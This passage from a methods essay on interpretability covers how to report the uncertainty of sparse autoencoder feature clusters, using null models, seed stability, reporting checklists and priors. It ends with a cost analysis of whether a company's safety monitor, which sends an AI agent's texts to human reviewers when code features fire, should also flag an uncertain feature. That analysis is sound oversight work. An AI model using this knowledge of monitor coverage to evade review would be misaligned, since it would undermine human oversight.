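5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State the scope of the claim and the alternatives that remain open.

The choice of null model can change a conclusion. One of the paper's experiments tested whether simple classifiers could tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers using the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available in the input, but the test doesn't support the claim that training put it there.

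Bootstrapping can reuse stored activations, and some null models need only one pass of data through the network, which limits the compute required. With 20 null results, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. However, a null test for SAE features on random-weight models requires training a new SAE for every random model, so it takes far more compute than the film-review test. Shuffled activations are the practical choice for most clustering studies, although they test a narrower claim.

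### What a report should contain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the usual reconstruction error. It also recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. The survey suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single features. That would help clustering studies, but the survey gives no figures for it.

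Their measure of seed stability is the average agreement between all pairs of $K$ runs:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

where $F_i$ is what run $i$ found and Align is any measure of similarity. With the ARI as that measure, the 100 partitions of the six features score 0.68. Like any average, this score doesn't show that only D moves, so Barez and colleagues' advice to separate robust findings from fragile ones and report both is more useful here.

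A report on feature clusters should cover the following:

- The items and exclusions: which features the researcher clustered, how many the filters removed and whether the choice came before or after the first results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.
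- The similarity measure, the algorithm and its settings.
- What the researcher varied and what stayed fixed. Readers need the second part to see which kinds of instability the study could not have found.
- The number of independent runs, or the effective number of posterior draws.
- The representative partition and the rule that selected it.
- A measure of spread around it.
- The unassigned items, with their main alternatives.
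- The null results, including any null model that the real data failed to beat.
- The sampled partitions as a file. For 16,384 features and 1,000 partitions, two bytes per label make about 33 megabytes, and readers can then calculate any summary that the paper left out.

For the six features, all of this fits into one paragraph. This invented report uses the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, as the similarity measure:

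> We clustered six features from one sparse autoencoder, chosen in advance, and excluded none. We measured similarity by the phi coefficient for two features firing in the same 256-token block. We resampled 50,000 documents 100 times. The language model, dictionary, algorithm and settings stayed fixed, so our results do not cover retraining. A, B and C shared a cluster in all 100 runs, as did E and F. These two groups never merged. D joined E and F in 40 runs, joined A, B and C in 35 and stood alone in 25, so we leave it unassigned. The figure shows {A, B, C} {D} {E, F}, the partition with the lowest average variation of information from the runs (0.37 bits). Every run's partition is within 0.54 bits of it. None of 99 data sets with activations shuffled within documents clustered as strongly (p = 0.01). The supplement contains all 100 partitions.

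The paragraph doesn't mention the number of clusters as a finding, and it makes no claim about how the model uses the features.

### Objections to reporting more

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of evaluations may be impractical for large studies. But only claims that extend beyond one dictionary require retraining. A researcher with a single SAE can resample documents instead and state that the results apply only to that SAE.

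A few retrainings can also be enough to reject a claim, even when they are too few to confirm it. If two features shared a cluster in 95% of retrainings, they would separate in two or more of three retrainings less than 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. If they shared a cluster in all three, the lower limit on the rate would be only 29%. A laboratory that releases SAEs could spare others much of the retraining by releasing versions trained from several seeds.

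A grouping can be useful without being unique, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view of explanations. P1 and P2 would work equally well for browsing a dictionary by topic. Researchers who report a grouping for this reason should claim that it is useful and test that claim, for example by comparing how quickly people find a feature with this grouping and with a random grouping of the same cluster sizes. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. This is reasonable as long as researchers label the clusters as hypotheses.

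Uniqueness matters more when someone else relies on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines circuit explanations that a company files with a regulator. It varies seven analytic choices, each defensible, and concludes that the evidence is not robust to these changes. A regulator who sees only one circuit, or one partition, can't know that another reasonable analysis would have produced a different one.

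Another objection is that precise probabilities mislead when the model behind them is poor. More computation doesn't fix this, because it reduces only numerical and search errors. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) proves that more computation can't show which answer is right when the observations don't distinguish between the possible answers.

A posterior can look informative even when the data contribute nothing. If P1, P2 and P3 fitted equally well, their posterior probabilities would follow the prior. Under a Chinese restaurant process with a concentration of 1, they would be 33%, 50% and 17%, and a reader could easily mistake the 50% for evidence in favour of P2. Authors can prevent this by printing the prior probabilities next to the posterior ones.

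Authors can also report a range. The probability that D belongs with the code features ranges from 21% to 35% across the four priors. The corresponding frequency ranges from 0% to 72% across the four combinations of similarity measure and neighbourhood size. The second range is about five times as wide, so an author with space for only one should report that one. Readers may find a range less impressive than a single probability, but it is much harder to misread.

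Finally, readers need one picture. A figure can show {A, B, C} and {E, F} as solid groups, with D in grey between them and dotted lines connecting it to both. The caption can give the three counts for D in a single line. For a large dictionary, the figure can show the stable core of each cluster and state how many features are left out.

### Deciding whether to monitor D

Some decisions have to be made before D's membership is settled. Suppose a company uses an AI agent in a setting where the agent must not write code. A monitor sends any text in which A, B or C fires to a human reviewer. The company has to decide whether the monitor should also send texts in which D fires but A, B and C don't.

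The simplest analysis assumes that all such texts are real cases if D belongs with the code features, and that none are if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that D belongs with them, $c_{miss}$ the cost of a missed case and $c_{alarm}$ the cost of a false alarm. Leaving D out costs $p\,c_{miss}$ per text on average, and including it costs $(1-p)\,c_{alarm}$. The company should therefore include D if

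$$p > \frac{c_{alarm}}{c_{alarm} + c_{miss}}$$

With $p$ = 0.35, the monitor should include D if a missed case is more than 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. In most safety applications it is far worse than that, so D should be included even though it probably isn't a code feature. The most probable partition, P1, puts D with mathematics, so a company that looked only at P1 would have left D out.

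The assumption behind this calculation is too simple, however. A code feature can fire on text that merely discusses programming, and a feature from another cluster can fire on real code. Suppose that 25% of the texts in question are real cases if D belongs with the code features, and 5% if it doesn't. The probability that a flagged text is a real case is then

$$0.35 \times 0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.05 = 0.12$$

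For every 1,000 such texts, leaving D out misses 120 cases and including it causes 880 false alarms. Including D is now justified only if a missed case is more than 7.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Probability needed to include D | Decision at 35% | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Leave out | Leave out |
| 2 | 33% | Include | Leave out |
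| 5 | 17% | Include | Leave out |
| 10 | 9% | Include | Include |
| 100 | 1% | Include | Include |

The company can also measure the 12% directly, without clustering. If reviewers read 200 texts in which D fires alone and find 24 real cases, the 95% interval is about 8% to 17%. Including D is the right choice if a missed case is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and leaving it out is right if a missed case is less than about 5 times as bad. Between those values, the company needs more texts read to decide. D's cluster no longer affects the decision, and neither does instability across seeds, because the monitor uses one fixed dictionary. If the company replaces the dictionary, it has to repeat the check.

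Membership probabilities remain useful for choosing which features to check, since reviewers can't read 200 texts for each of 16,384 features. They also matter when real cases are too rare to count. If the monitor were looking for a kind of deception that nobody had yet observed in the model, the company would have to rely on the uncertain 35%. It should then repeat the calculation over the whole range of plausible values. At 4%, the frequency under one of the overlap-coefficient settings, D would belong in the monitor only if a missed case were more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If the company puts the ratio at 100, D belongs in the monitor at 4% as well as at 72%. Under the other overlap-coefficient setting, D never joined the code features in 25 resamples, but the true frequency could still be more than 10%.
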